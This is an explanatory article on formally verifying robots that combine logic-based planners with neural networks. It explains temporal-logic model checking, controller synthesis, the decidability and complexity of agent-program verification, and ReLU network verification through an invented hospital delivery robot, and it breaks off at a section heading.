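# Verifying robots that combine logical reasoning with learned decision-making, and what it costs

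## What are these robots, and what would it mean to verify one?

Some robots choose their actions using two layers. A logic layer holds explicit rules, beliefs, goals and plans, and uses them to derive what the robot should do next. A learned layer, usually one or more neural networks, is trained to recognise objects in camera images or to turn an instruction such as "drive to the next room" into wheel speeds. Researchers call these neuro-symbolic robots. Verifying one means establishing that it meets a stated requirement, for example that a warehouse robot never drives into an aisle where somebody is working.

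Engineers combine the layers because each is weak where the other is strong. *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics* (Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues) points out that people can explain a symbolic system's reasoning and prove it correct, but the system becomes fragile when the robot's body, surroundings or task change in ways the designers did not foresee. Neural networks handle raw sensor data far better, but *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) observes that in many robots run by a single network from camera to motor, engineers have few ways to state or audit what the robot must not do.

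### Three ways of joining the layers

In the simplest arrangement, the robot applies logic to the output of learned perception to decide what to do. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) describes one such system for handling objects. A neural translator turns an image into symbolic statements, such as "this block is on that one", each with a probability. A planner then builds a sequence of actions from the statements that are certain enough. The actions can include picking and placing, as well as ones that only gather information, such as looking closer or pushing an obstacle aside.

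A logical planner can also call learned skills. A skill is a learned policy for one step of a plan, and a policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives an action for each situation. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments. The learned controller manages short movements well but is brittle over long procedures, so an explicit task graph records which steps depend on which and where the procedure branches, and a memory tracks the current step.

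*Online Learning and Planning in Cognitive Hierarchies* (Hengst, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what passes between planner and skill with a robot that has to cross a building of five rooms. It can take either of two routes, one with fewer doorways and one that is shorter. The skill, which is the lower layer, learns by trial and error how to reach each door within a room, even though the wheels slip and a move goes in the intended direction only 80% of the time. It passes the learned cost of each crossing up to a symbolic planner. The planner, which never deals with wheel slip, picks the route with the lowest total cost and sends the name of the next door down to the skill, which has no representation of the route.

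In the remaining arrangement, logical rules constrain a learned policy. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, uses a version of it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its learned driving model produces. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The rules are explicit, but the layer is partly AI-based, so the checking is not pure logic. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, gave a reason for such caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate.

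### The ward robot

The ward robot, an invented example, carries medicines around a hospital floor where a pharmacy, a nurses' station and an isolation room all open onto one corridor. Its logic layer plans the deliveries under the rule "never enter the isolation room while it is occupied". Its learned layer consists of an occupancy classifier and a set of navigation skills. The classifier is a neural network that takes a camera image of the isolation room and returns "occupied" or "empty" to the planner. The planner calls the navigation skills to drive the robot from one place to the next.

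Real robots do similar work. *Robot Representation and Reasoning with Knowledge from Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes one that asks people what they want delivered and then fetches it. People supplied its rules, including that morning sun through east-facing windows can blind its laser sensors, and the robot learned from experience how often its movements succeed in each place.

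### A model, and requirements on it

An exhaustive check runs on a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, because nobody can run one on a real setting such as a hospital. The standard model is a transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which states can follow each state under each action, a set of starting states, a set of basic yes/no statements, and a labelling that lists which statements are true in each state.

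For the ward robot, a state can consist of the robot's place (one of four, counting the corridor) and whether a person is in the isolation room, which makes eight states. The robot can wait or move to an adjoining place. An action may have several outcomes because people come and go while the robot drives. The labels record facts such as "robot in isolation room" and "isolation room occupied". A behaviour of the model is a sequence of states that the relation permits. A specification is a requirement, written in a formal language, that divides the behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The language is usually a temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

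Even writing the specification takes care. Manganaris and colleagues use an office robot that must never be in a busy conference room. If the ward robot had a rule like that, it could comply only by never entering the isolation room, because a patient might walk in after the robot had entered an empty room. Its rule therefore forbids any "enter" action that starts from a state labeled "occupied".

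That rule is a safety requirement, meaning that something bad must never happen. If the robot breaks it, a finite recording of the robot's movements is enough to show the breach. A robot that stays on its charger forever satisfies the rule, so the hospital also needs a liveness requirement, meaning that something good must eventually happen. In this case, every medicine that leaves the pharmacy must eventually reach its destination. No finite recording can show a breach of that requirement, because the delivery might still come. "Every medicine arrives within twenty minutes" is a safety requirement, because a recording can show that twenty minutes passed without a delivery.

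A probabilistic requirement sets a bound on the probability of an outcome, for example "the chance of a forbidden entry during one shift is below one in a million". Checking it requires a model with a probability on every transition. Engineers usually estimate these probabilities from data, and the result is only as accurate as the estimates.

### What counts as evidence

A proof covers every behaviour of the model. Model checking, the best-known automatic way to get one, explores all of these behaviours and either confirms that the model meets the specification or returns a counterexample, a behaviour that violates it. With eight states, a person could do this on paper. The result is certain for the model, but it applies to the robot only as far as the model accurately represents it.

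Statistical evidence comes from a sample of real or simulated runs. Suppose the ward robot passes the isolation room 3,000 times without a forbidden entry. If its true rate of forbidden entries were one in 1,000 passages, the chance of 3,000 clean passages would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. An engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly one in 1,000. Claiming a rate below one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million clean passages. The calculation assumes that the passages are independent and that future ones resemble past ones, which may not hold if the hospital adds a wing or changes its uniforms.

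Testing means putting the robot in chosen situations and observing what happens. Searching for counterexamples, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, is good at finding faults but cannot show that none remain. A run-time checker monitors the robot while it works and can stop an action that would break a rule. It doesn't have to predict everything that might happen, but it does need sensors that detect the danger in time.

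Most verification proposals combine several methods. *Cognitive Robotics*, by Heintz, Lakemeyer and McIlraith, describes a proposal by Michael Fisher of the University of Manchester to use formal proof for the core decision-making, various kinds of testing for other components, and monitoring during operation to catch anomalies and violations.

Writers use the word "verification" loosely. In software engineering, it means checking a design and its implementation against the specified requirements, while validation means checking whether the system does what people wanted from it. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) follows that usage. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition, under which a verified system is provably safe under all disturbances. It classes a test campaign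 that found no failures, or a failure probability below some threshold, as validation. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether learned robots "can be verified" arises because writers are using different definitions.

### How hard a check can be

Proof takes computation, and the amount needed can grow very fast because every extra yes/no fact in the model doubles the number of states. In Lu and colleagues' example of a navigation map, recording whether a person stands in each of ten grid cells makes the state space about 1,000 times bigger.

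Computer scientists sort problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. They count an algorithm as efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as the square or the cube; this is polynomial time. Four terms for harder problems matter for verification:

- **NP-complete** problems have solutions that are easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. "Is there a round trip past all forty wards that takes under an hour?" is of this kind: anyone can add up the times for a proposed trip. An efficient method for one NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for all of them.
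- **PSPACE** is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, if it may take as long as it likes. The hardest of them are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. A standard example is whether any plan at all reaches a goal, given a compact list of actions and their effects. The shortest plan may be so long that even writing it out is impractical.
- **Exponential time** means that each addition to the input multiplies the work. If one more fact doubles it, twenty more facts multiply it by about a million, and forty by about a trillion.
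- **Undecidable** problems have no algorithm that gives the right answer in every case, however much time and memory it has. Whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop is the classic one.

These labels describe the worst case. A tool may solve thousands of practical instances of an NP-complete problem in seconds, and it may succeed on many instances of an undecidable one. But no method can be quick and right on every instance of an undecidable problem, and probably none can be for an NP-complete problem.

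### Two correct layers, one incorrect robot

Suppose engineers have model-checked the ward robot's planner on the eight-state model and found no forbidden entry. Suppose also that the occupancy classifier meets its specification of recognising an occupied room at least 99 times in 100. Both layers are correct by their own standards, but the robot can still walk in on a patient because the classifier's specification lets it miss one occupied room in 100.

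The planner can read only a stored belief about the room, not the room's actual state. An accurate model therefore needs one more yes/no fact, "the robot believes the room is empty", which raises the number of states from eight to sixteen. In some of these states the belief is false. For example, the robot may be in the corridor and believe the room is empty when it is occupied. The planner's rule permits "enter", the robot enters, and a model checker would return this one-step behaviour as a counterexample. The earlier proof was correct for the smaller model, but that model did not distinguish between what the robot believed and what was true.

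In a hypothetical example, if the robot comes to an occupied isolation room twenty times a day and the classifier fails to detect the occupant one time in a hundred, the robot will enter a room it is forbidden to enter about once every five days, even though it correctly applies its rule to the classifier's output every time.

Better vision would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a belief that was true when the camera took the picture can be false by the time the robot reaches the door. The navigation skills may also move the robot in ways the planner doesn't assume. On the planner's map, the trip from the pharmacy to the nurses' station runs along the corridor, but training may have rewarded the skill only for arriving, so the robot may cut through an open isolation room on the way.

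Existing robot programs have the same structure. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) model-checks the decision-making program of a robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. The program may start an inspection only if it holds no belief that there is radiation at the robot's current location. The model checking covers what the program decides given its beliefs, but not whether a radiation reading produces the right belief, which depends on other components. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) uses the same programming language for a search robot, whose program also receives beliefs from the sensors and sends movement commands to separate motor code.

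Designers sometimes open this gap on purpose to save computation. Zhang and Sridharan (2020) note in *A Survey of Knowledge-based Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* that some systems enter a merely probable statement into the logic layer as true, which can lead to incorrect inferences. An illustrative case from Wickramarachchi and colleagues at Bosch shows how that could happen. A robot must fasten a screw. The vision model identifies the screw's thread as size M3 with a confidence of 0.70, and the design files give the hole as M3 with certainty. When the planner checks whether the two are compatible, it receives the answer "true", without the 0.70. Their design does keep the confidence on record, so that the planner can hold back on doubtful facts, and it aborts the tightening if the resistance rises too quickly. They also state that the planning check holds only with respect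 to the abstract model and the stated assumptions.

### The open problem

Researchers have described this difficulty in similar terms for years. Zhang and Sridharan called for careful study of the trade-offs between how much a representation can express, what levels of detail it supports, how much computation the reasoning takes, and whether anyone can establish that the robot behaves as desired. Hengst and colleagues observe that engineers may understand each component well while the behaviour of the whole remains unclear. Renkhoff and colleagues write that current techniques are partly sufficient for the symbolic and neural parts separately, but that some combined designs need adjusted or entirely new methods.

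Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) give the latest statement of the problem in a workshop programme, *Making Embodied AI Reliable*. They say the obstacle is the lack of a suitable level of description. A goal such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to formalise, while pixels and neural activations are too low-level to express requirements. They consider it computationally intractable to verify the whole robot at once, and would rather prove guarantees for each module and reason about how the guarantees combine.

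The most specific goals date from September 2022, when about thirty researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Heintz and colleagues report that the working group on verification judged that existing methods handle only relatively simple cases, and set targets for five and ten years ahead.

| | Within five years (2027) | Within ten years (2032) |
|---|---|---|
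| Planners | Verified tools that check individual plans; planners guaranteed to produce verified solutions | Methods for formally verifying planners and other solvers |
| Skills | Verified skills, under possibly strong assumptions about sensors and outside behaviour | Methods for verifying skills under weaker assumptions |
| Whole robots | A principled combination of testing, advance verification and run-time verification for static systems | Simple verified robots that achieve non-trivial goals; verification of simple robots that learn |
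| What to verify | Early agreement with regulators, including ways to quantify abstract properties | A formal understanding of what can be verified |

Even in the ten-year column, the only verified robots are simple ones. Robots that keep learning appear only in that column, and they raise a question Roy and colleagues had asked the year before, about which kinds of learning engineers can apply to a formal language and still be able to guarantee correctness. They argue that learning by itself yields only statistical guarantees, which address robustness but not safety, so some structure outside the learner has to provide safety. They also suspect that the traditional demands of verification may conflict directly with the goals of learning, because verification requires the specification and the possible disturbances to be fixed in advance.

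If the ward robot learns that the corridor is slow at noon, its planner will prefer other delivery times, but the set of permitted actions stays the same, so a safety proof that covered all of them still holds. A proof about the probability of late deliveries no longer holds, because the numbers it relied on have changed. If the robot retrains its classifier, the meaning of "occupied" in its logic layer shifts, and every conclusion that relied on the old error rate needs new evidence. Learning can also revise the symbols themselves. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes theoretical guarantees as feasible while the level of abstraction stays fixed, but as largely an open question once it changes during learning.

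## How is the logic layer checked, and what does a richer logic cost?

A logic layer suits automatic checking because its states are separate and its rules are explicit, so a tool can list what the robot may do in each state and follow every possibility. The time this takes depends on the number of states and how expressive the specification language is. Some languages for programming the layer are so expressive that no algorithm can check every program written in them.

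### Model checking step by step

Engineers often write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes one sequence of states at a time. LTL adds four operators to "and", "or", "not" and "implies": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next moment" and U for "until". In LTL, the ward robot's rule is:

G ((occupied and not inside) → X not inside)

Here "occupied" means a person is in the isolation room, "inside" means the robot is in it, and the arrow means "implies". Whenever the room is occupied and the robot is outside, the robot must still be outside at the next moment. The delivery requirement is G (collected → F delivered). Engineers usually write such formulas by hand, but researchers also generate them from plain English.

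A model checker looks for violations, so it starts by negating the rule:

F (occupied and not inside and X inside)

The tool turns this formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels of a behaviour one state at a time and accepts the behaviours that match the formula. Here the automaton has three states of its own: "clear", "alert" and "breach". It starts in "clear" and moves to "alert" when the room is occupied and the robot is outside. If the robot is inside at the next moment, the automaton moves to "breach" and stays there. If the robot is still outside, the automaton remains in "alert" while the room is occupied and returns to "clear" once the room is empty. It accepts any behaviour that takes it to "breach".

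Next, the tool pairs each of the robot model's eight states with each of the automaton's three states, giving 24 pairs. It follows every transition from the starting pairs. If the planner enters a room only when it is empty, the search reaches eight of the 24 pairs, none of which contains "breach", so the rule holds. If a programmer leaves out the planner's test for an empty room, the search reaches "breach", and the path there is the counterexample.

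The delivery requirement needs a different search, because no finite path can violate it. A finite model has finitely many pairs, so an endless run must eventually revisit one. The tool therefore looks for a path into a loop on which the medicine never arrives. If the medicine is for the patient in the isolation room, the tool will find such a path, on which the patient never leaves and the robot waits in the corridor forever. The engineers then have to weaken one of the two requirements or assume that the room is empty from time to time.

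Manganaris and colleagues note that every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton, but that automata can also express requirements that LTL cannot. A standard example is "the light is on at every second step, whatever happens in between."

### State explosion

Suppose the hospital map has ten rooms and ten doors, and each door is either open or shut. The robot can be in any of the ten rooms, and the doors have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so the model has 10,240 states. With thirty doors, it has 10 × 2^30, or about 10.7 billion. This growth is called state explosion and is the main practical limit on model checking.

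Symbolic model checkers store a set of states as a formula instead of listing the states one by one. For example, the formula "door 3 is open" represents half of the 10.7 billion states. The checker can then compute the successors of the whole set in one operation, which works well as long as the sets have short formulas. Bounded model checking uses a solver for logical formulas to check whether a violation can occur within a given number of steps. It finds short counterexamples quickly, but finding no violation within 20 steps doesn't rule out one at step 21.

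Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, tried both kinds of check on a drone that inspects pylons. Its decision rules use 16 variables, such as whether the battery is "ok", "low" or "critical". They also modelled the code that converts a battery reading into one of those three values. When they treated altitude, distance and battery level as real numbers, the model had infinitely many states, and the model checker nuXmv had to use extensions of bounded checking that can miss a long counterexample. When they limited the readings to a finite range of whole numbers, the check was complete, but the model represented the drone's surroundings less precisely. NuXmv verified all the properties within a few seconds in both versions.

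Dinh and Holvoet wrote assumptions about the drone's surroundings in LTL instead of building a detailed model of them, then checked the formula "assumptions → property". For example, the drone visits every inspection point only if the operator never aborts the mission and obstacles eventually stop blocking its way. They found some of the assumptions by reading counterexamples, which revealed failures they had not thought of when designing the drone.

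### What each specification language can express

LTL can't express every useful requirement. For example, it can't state that the robot could still return to its charger, because that concerns several possible futures at once. The table compares LTL with four other languages. The complexity figures are standard worst-case results for a model whose states are listed one by one.

| Language | What it can express | Ward robot example | Cost of an exhaustive check |
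|---|---|---|---|
| Computation tree logic (CTL) | What can or must happen across branching futures | From every reachable state, some path leads back to the charger | Proportional to model size times formula length |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | The order of events along each behaviour | Never enter while the room is occupied | PSPACE-complete; proportional to model size, but exponential in formula length |
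| Signal temporal logic (STL) | Measured quantities and real time | For the next 60 seconds, stay at least 0.5 metres from any person | Cheap for one recorded run; undecidable in general for all runs of a system with continuous motion |
| Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) | Bounds on the probability of an outcome | The chance of a forbidden entry within 1,000 steps is below one in a million | Polynomial in model size; also grows with formula length and with any step limit |
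| Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) | What a robot or team can bring about, whatever others do | The robot has a strategy for reaching the pharmacy, however people move | Proportional to model size times formula length if everyone sees the whole state; undecidable in general for teams whose members each see only part of it and remember what they saw |

LTL checking is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, but in practice it is often only slightly harder than CTL checking, because requirements tend to be short and models large. The ward robot's rule needs only three automaton states, while the thirty doors multiply the number of states in the model by a billion. If engineers describe the model compactly, as a list of doors and rules, CTL checking also becomes PSPACE-complete, because the short description stands for exponentially many states.

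STL also measures how well a run meets a requirement. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people and its closest approach is 0.7 metres, the run meets the requirement with a margin of 0.2 metres. If its closest approach is 0.4 metres, the margin is −0.1 metres. Training tools can use this margin to steer the robot towards safer behaviour, and testing tools can use it to search for riskier behaviour.

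Checking properties in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) takes much more computation when agents see only part of their environment, as robots usually do. A team of ward robots, for example, would rarely see the whole hospital. Researchers who apply strategic logic to neural agents therefore check properties over only a fixed number of steps.

### Checking a controller and synthesising one

Model checking requires a finished controller, whereas synthesis starts from the specification and either computes a controller that satisfies it or establishes that none exists. It treats the task as a game in which the surroundings make moves, such as a patient entering a room, and the controller responds. To win, the controller must satisfy the specification for every possible sequence of moves by the surroundings.

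Synthesis is much harder than checking. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) reports that synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the work grows roughly like 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n, which is 65,536 when n is 4, about 4.3 billion when n is 5, and about 18 billion billion when n is 6.

The first exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton. The automaton may also rely on guesses about the future, such as "from now on the medicine never arrives". A model checker can try every guess, because it only needs to find one violating run. A controller has to act before it knows what the patients will do, so synthesis needs an automaton without guesses, and removing them can add a second exponential. Hofmann and Claßen add that synthesis for LTLf, a version of LTL for behaviours that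 end, is in the same complexity class, though its tools usually perform better.

Robot engineers often use a restricted part of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has starting conditions, rules for which moves are allowed next, and goals that must recur forever. The robot must meet its goals whenever the specification's assumptions hold. For the ward robot, the assumption could be that the isolation room is empty again and again, and the goal could be that the robot delivers to it again and again. A winning strategy is to wait in the corridor until the room is empty and then go in.

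GR(1) takes less computation because the rules for allowed moves already define the positions of the game, so the tool doesn't have to translate an arbitrary formula or remove guesses from an automaton. It repeatedly computes the positions from which the robot can force progress towards its next goal, and the work is polynomial in the number of positions. However, engineers have to write requirements in a restricted form. "Every collected medicine is eventually delivered" doesn't fit that form directly, so they add a yes/no fact that records whether a delivery is outstanding. Each such fact doubles the number of positions, so state explosion is still a problem.

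Reasoning about timing takes further computation. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) discusses a factory robot whose camera takes time to start up but can interfere with a machine's light barrier if left on, so it has to be switched on shortly before the robot needs it. Hofmann proved that an algorithm can synthesise controllers under such timing constraints, but found that the method doesn't scale well. A second method scaled better. It makes simplifying assumptions that reduce the task to checking whether a system with clocks can reach a given state, which existing tools can do.

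### Checking a belief-desire-intention program

Some tools check the robot's program itself, so engineers don't need a separate model, which might not match the program. These tools work on belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, which store what the robot believes, what it wants to achieve and which plans it has committed to. In Gwendolen, one BDI language, each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. For the ward robot, the trigger could be a new goal to deliver to the isolation room, the guard a belief that the room is empty, and the body the command to enter.

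*Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes early work on BDI programs, which translated AgentSpeak programs into input for the model checker SPIN. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes the alternative of checking a property against every actual execution of the program. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for BDI languages. It is part of the MCAPL (Model-checking Agent Programming Languages) toolkit, which also helps developers build interpreters for these languages in Java.

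AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a version of the Java virtual machine that can run every path through a program. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes the search. At each step, a scheduler lists the agents that could act. The tool picks one, follows that path to its end, then backs up and tries another. It recognises states it has seen before and builds the combined automaton as it goes. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that all this happens before the robot starts work, so the check doesn't slow the robot down.

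The program still needs input from its sensors. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* replaces the sensors with random choices. Whenever the paper's search robot checks for a human, it receives either "human" or "no human", and AJPF explores both cases. The paper proves that the robot never believes it can leave the area unless it believes it has found the human or believes the area is empty. This result doesn't depend on whether the sensors are accurate. Proving that the robot actually finds the human requires assuming that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the human stays still.

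They also checked a program that controls satellites flying in formation:

| Failures included in the check | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster can break | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any of three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

The rows test slightly different properties, and the times come from a 2013 paper and a laptop of that period. In the longest run, AJPF handled about 3.5 states per second. At that rate, checking a model with 10,240 states would take about 50 minutes, and checking the thirty-door map would take nearly a century. The team called the technology very slow and attributed this to having to run real code to generate each new state. When they tried to verify that the satellite recovers from faults in all three thrusters, the automaton was too large to build in a reasonable time.

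The check found faults that simulation and testing had missed. The program had no plan for a thruster that breaks after the satellite has aborted its manoeuvre, or for one that reports a fault again after a repair. Random inputs also make AJPF explore cases that look impossible, such as a driver braking and accelerating at the same time in a cruise-control example. This makes the search larger, but the team pointed out that a faulty sensor could send that combination.

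NuXmv checked the drone's decision rules in only seconds because it worked on a compact description of them. Somebody must then check that the description matches the code. The satellite team explored a compromise in which AJPF generates a model from the program and passes it to a faster model checker.

### Golog and unlimited numbers of objects

AJPF's property language has no real way to express "every" or "some", so the search-robot team's "every square" stood for a list of the nine squares on their grid. Golog, a robot programming language based on the situation calculus (a logic for reasoning about actions and their effects), does not have this limit. *Logic, Probability and Action* (Belle, 2020) explains that Golog has the usual loops and conditions, but its basic instructions are actions defined by logical axioms. A program can be a fixed sequence of actions, an open search for any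 sequence that reaches the goal, or something in between.

A Golog program can therefore instruct the ward robot to deliver every medicine in the pharmacy, including medicines that nobody has ordered yet. The model then has infinitely many states, and verification is undecidable in general. An unlimited supply of objects can serve as unlimited memory, which lets a Golog program imitate any computer program. A general verification method would then have to decide whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do.

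*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) makes verification decidable again by limiting how many facts can hold at one time. Its example is a warehouse with k storage places and a loading dock, each holding at most one item. New items may keep arriving forever, but at most k + 1 are present at once. The rules don't depend on the items' names, so two situations with the same pattern of full and empty places can count as one. This reduces the infinite model to a finite one that satisfies exactly the same formulas in the paper's specification language.

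Verification under this restriction is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. The ward robot would meet the restriction if its tray held at most four medicines and each room had limited shelf space. Engineers can impose a limit on any program by blocking every action that would exceed it, but the robot may then get stuck unless some other action frees up space.

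Another restriction rules out cycles in how facts depend on each other. Suppose the instruction "unload" moves everything on the tray to the robot's current room. Which medicines change rooms then depends on which are on the tray. If "load" puts everything in the room on the tray, then which medicines go onto the tray depends on which are in the room, and the two facts form a cycle. Hofmann and Claßen list theories without such cycles among the decidable cases, if each formula uses at most two variables and the program chooses objects only from a finite list. The ward robot's engineers could break the cycle by having it load medicines one at a time, by name.

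### Programs that act on noisy beliefs

So far the robot has treated each belief as true or false. A belief program, an extension of Golog, can test how strongly the robot believes something, for example "enter only if the room is empty with probability at least 99%". In Belle's description, the robot gives a weight to each possible world, and after a sensor reading it multiplies each weight by the probability of that reading in that world.

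Suppose the ward robot starts with a 50% belief that the isolation room is empty. Its classifier returns "empty" for 1% of occupied rooms and 95% of empty ones. After one "empty" reading, the weights are 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for occupied and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for empty. The robot's belief rises to 0.475 / 0.48, or 98.96%. That is just under the threshold, so the program has the robot look again.

Liu and Lakemeyer (2022) proved in *On the Verification of Belief Programs* that verifying belief programs is undecidable in general. Their proof uses machines that jump between states at random as they read letters. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some sequence of letters takes it to an accepting state with at least a given probability. A belief program can imitate any of these machines, with each letter becoming an action and the robot's degrees of belief matching the machine's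 probabilities. An algorithm that could verify every belief program could therefore also decide this question for every machine, so no such algorithm exists.

Simplifying the actions doesn't help much. The problem stays undecidable if the effects of actions never depend on the current state but their probabilities can. It also stays undecidable if the probabilities are fixed, which rules out sensing, but the effects can depend on the state in a limited way. Liu and Lakemeyer left open the case in which neither depends on the state.

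Verification becomes decidable when the specification is restricted. Every "until" or "eventually" must have a deadline of k steps, and no statement about probability may contain another one. Only action sequences of up to k steps then matter, and the possible starting worlds fall into finitely many groups, with all the worlds in a group behaving alike. An existing probabilistic model checker can then check one finite model per group.

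In one example, a robot on a line is looking for coffee, which is at position 2. The robot starts at position 0 or further left, but believes it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. A command to move one step works half the time. The coffee sensor gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the robot is one step away, although the robot believes the sensor is perfect. The property to check is that, from every possible start, the robot has at least a 5% chance of becoming certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. If it starts at position 0, the chance is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. The property fails because the chance is zero from any other starting position.

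The fragment can express "the robot never does this" or "the robot eventually does that" only with a deadline, and long deadlines take a lot of computation. The construction keeps a separate state for each action sequence, so with two possible outcomes per step, 20 steps give about a million sequences and 40 give about a trillion.

The specification language also has no basic statements about the world itself, only about what the robot believes. In the coffee example, the robot becomes certain only when it has moved to position 1 and its sensor has given a false alarm, so it is wrong whenever it becomes certain. For the ward robot, engineers could verify how likely the robot is to become 99% sure that the isolation room is empty, but they couldn't use this language to require that the room actually be empty.

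## What can be proved about the learned layer?

The ward robot's occupancy classifier and navigation skills are neural networks, which have no rules for a verification tool to explore. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions. Because the calculation is a known formula, engineers can prove some statements about it.

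Such a statement consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the output. One example is that the classifier still returns "occupied" if the brightness of each pixel in a particular photograph of the occupied room changes by up to 1%. Researchers call this property local robustness. A verifier either proves the condition for every input in the set, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time. The hospital needs the classifier to return "occupied" whenever somebody is in the room, but that requirement doesn't fit this form because nobody can write a formula for all the images that show a person, which is also why the robot needs a classifier.

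### One unit, exactly and approximately

Most of the networks that engineers verify consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU receives a weighted sum x and returns y = max(0, x), so it turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose x can be anything between −2 and 3. With a binary variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

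y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ 3a,  y ≤ x + 2(1 − a)

If a is 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x. If a is 0, y ≤ 3a becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. Engineers can encode every unit this way, add the negation of the requirement and pass everything to a solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the requirement holds.

The binary variables are what make this slow. If a may instead take any value between 0 and 1, only ordinary linear inequalities remain, and solvers can handle those in polynomial time. The two upper limits on y are then equal when a = (x + 2)/5, which gives the linear relaxation:

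y ≤ 3(x + 2)/5

On a graph, the permitted points now fill a triangle with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3), while the real unit follows only the triangle's two lower edges. The error is largest at x = 0, where the unit returns 0 but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 1.2. The relaxation is sound because the triangle contains every point the unit can produce, but a violation found in the relaxed version may not exist in the real network.

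### Why the cases multiply

A unit whose input always stays on one side of zero is linear and needs no binary variable. Only units that can be either on or off add cases, and n of them give up to 2^n combinations. The networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers often use as a test problem, have 300 units each, so there could be up to 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number.

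Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by alternating bound propagation with branching. Bound propagation starts from the range of the inputs and computes upper and lower limits for every unit, layer by layer. If the limits on the output satisfy the requirement, the proof is complete. If they don't, the tool branches on one unit, splitting the problem into a case where the unit is on and a case where it is off, and computes tighter limits for each.

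A network with two units shows the effect. Both units take the same input x, again between −2 and 3. One returns y₁ = max(0, x), the other y₂ = max(0, x − 1), and the network's output is z = y₁ − 2y₂. The requirement is that z never exceeds 1.5. Its true maximum is 1, at x = 1. Under the relaxation, though, y₁ can be as high as 1.8 there while y₂ is 0, so the tool can only establish that z is at most 1.8. It therefore branches on y₁. When x is negative, y₁ is 0 and z can't exceed 0. When x is positive, y₁ equals x and z can't exceed 1. This completes the proof without branching on y₂. In a network with 300 undecided units, settling one case after three branchings removes the need to check 2^297 combinations.

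*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools that competed in this year's annual contest for network verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branching and runs on graphics processors, which can work on many branches at once. One group of test problems came from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units. The rewritten network is harder to verify, so the difficulty depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes.

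### NP-completeness and the refuted hypothesis

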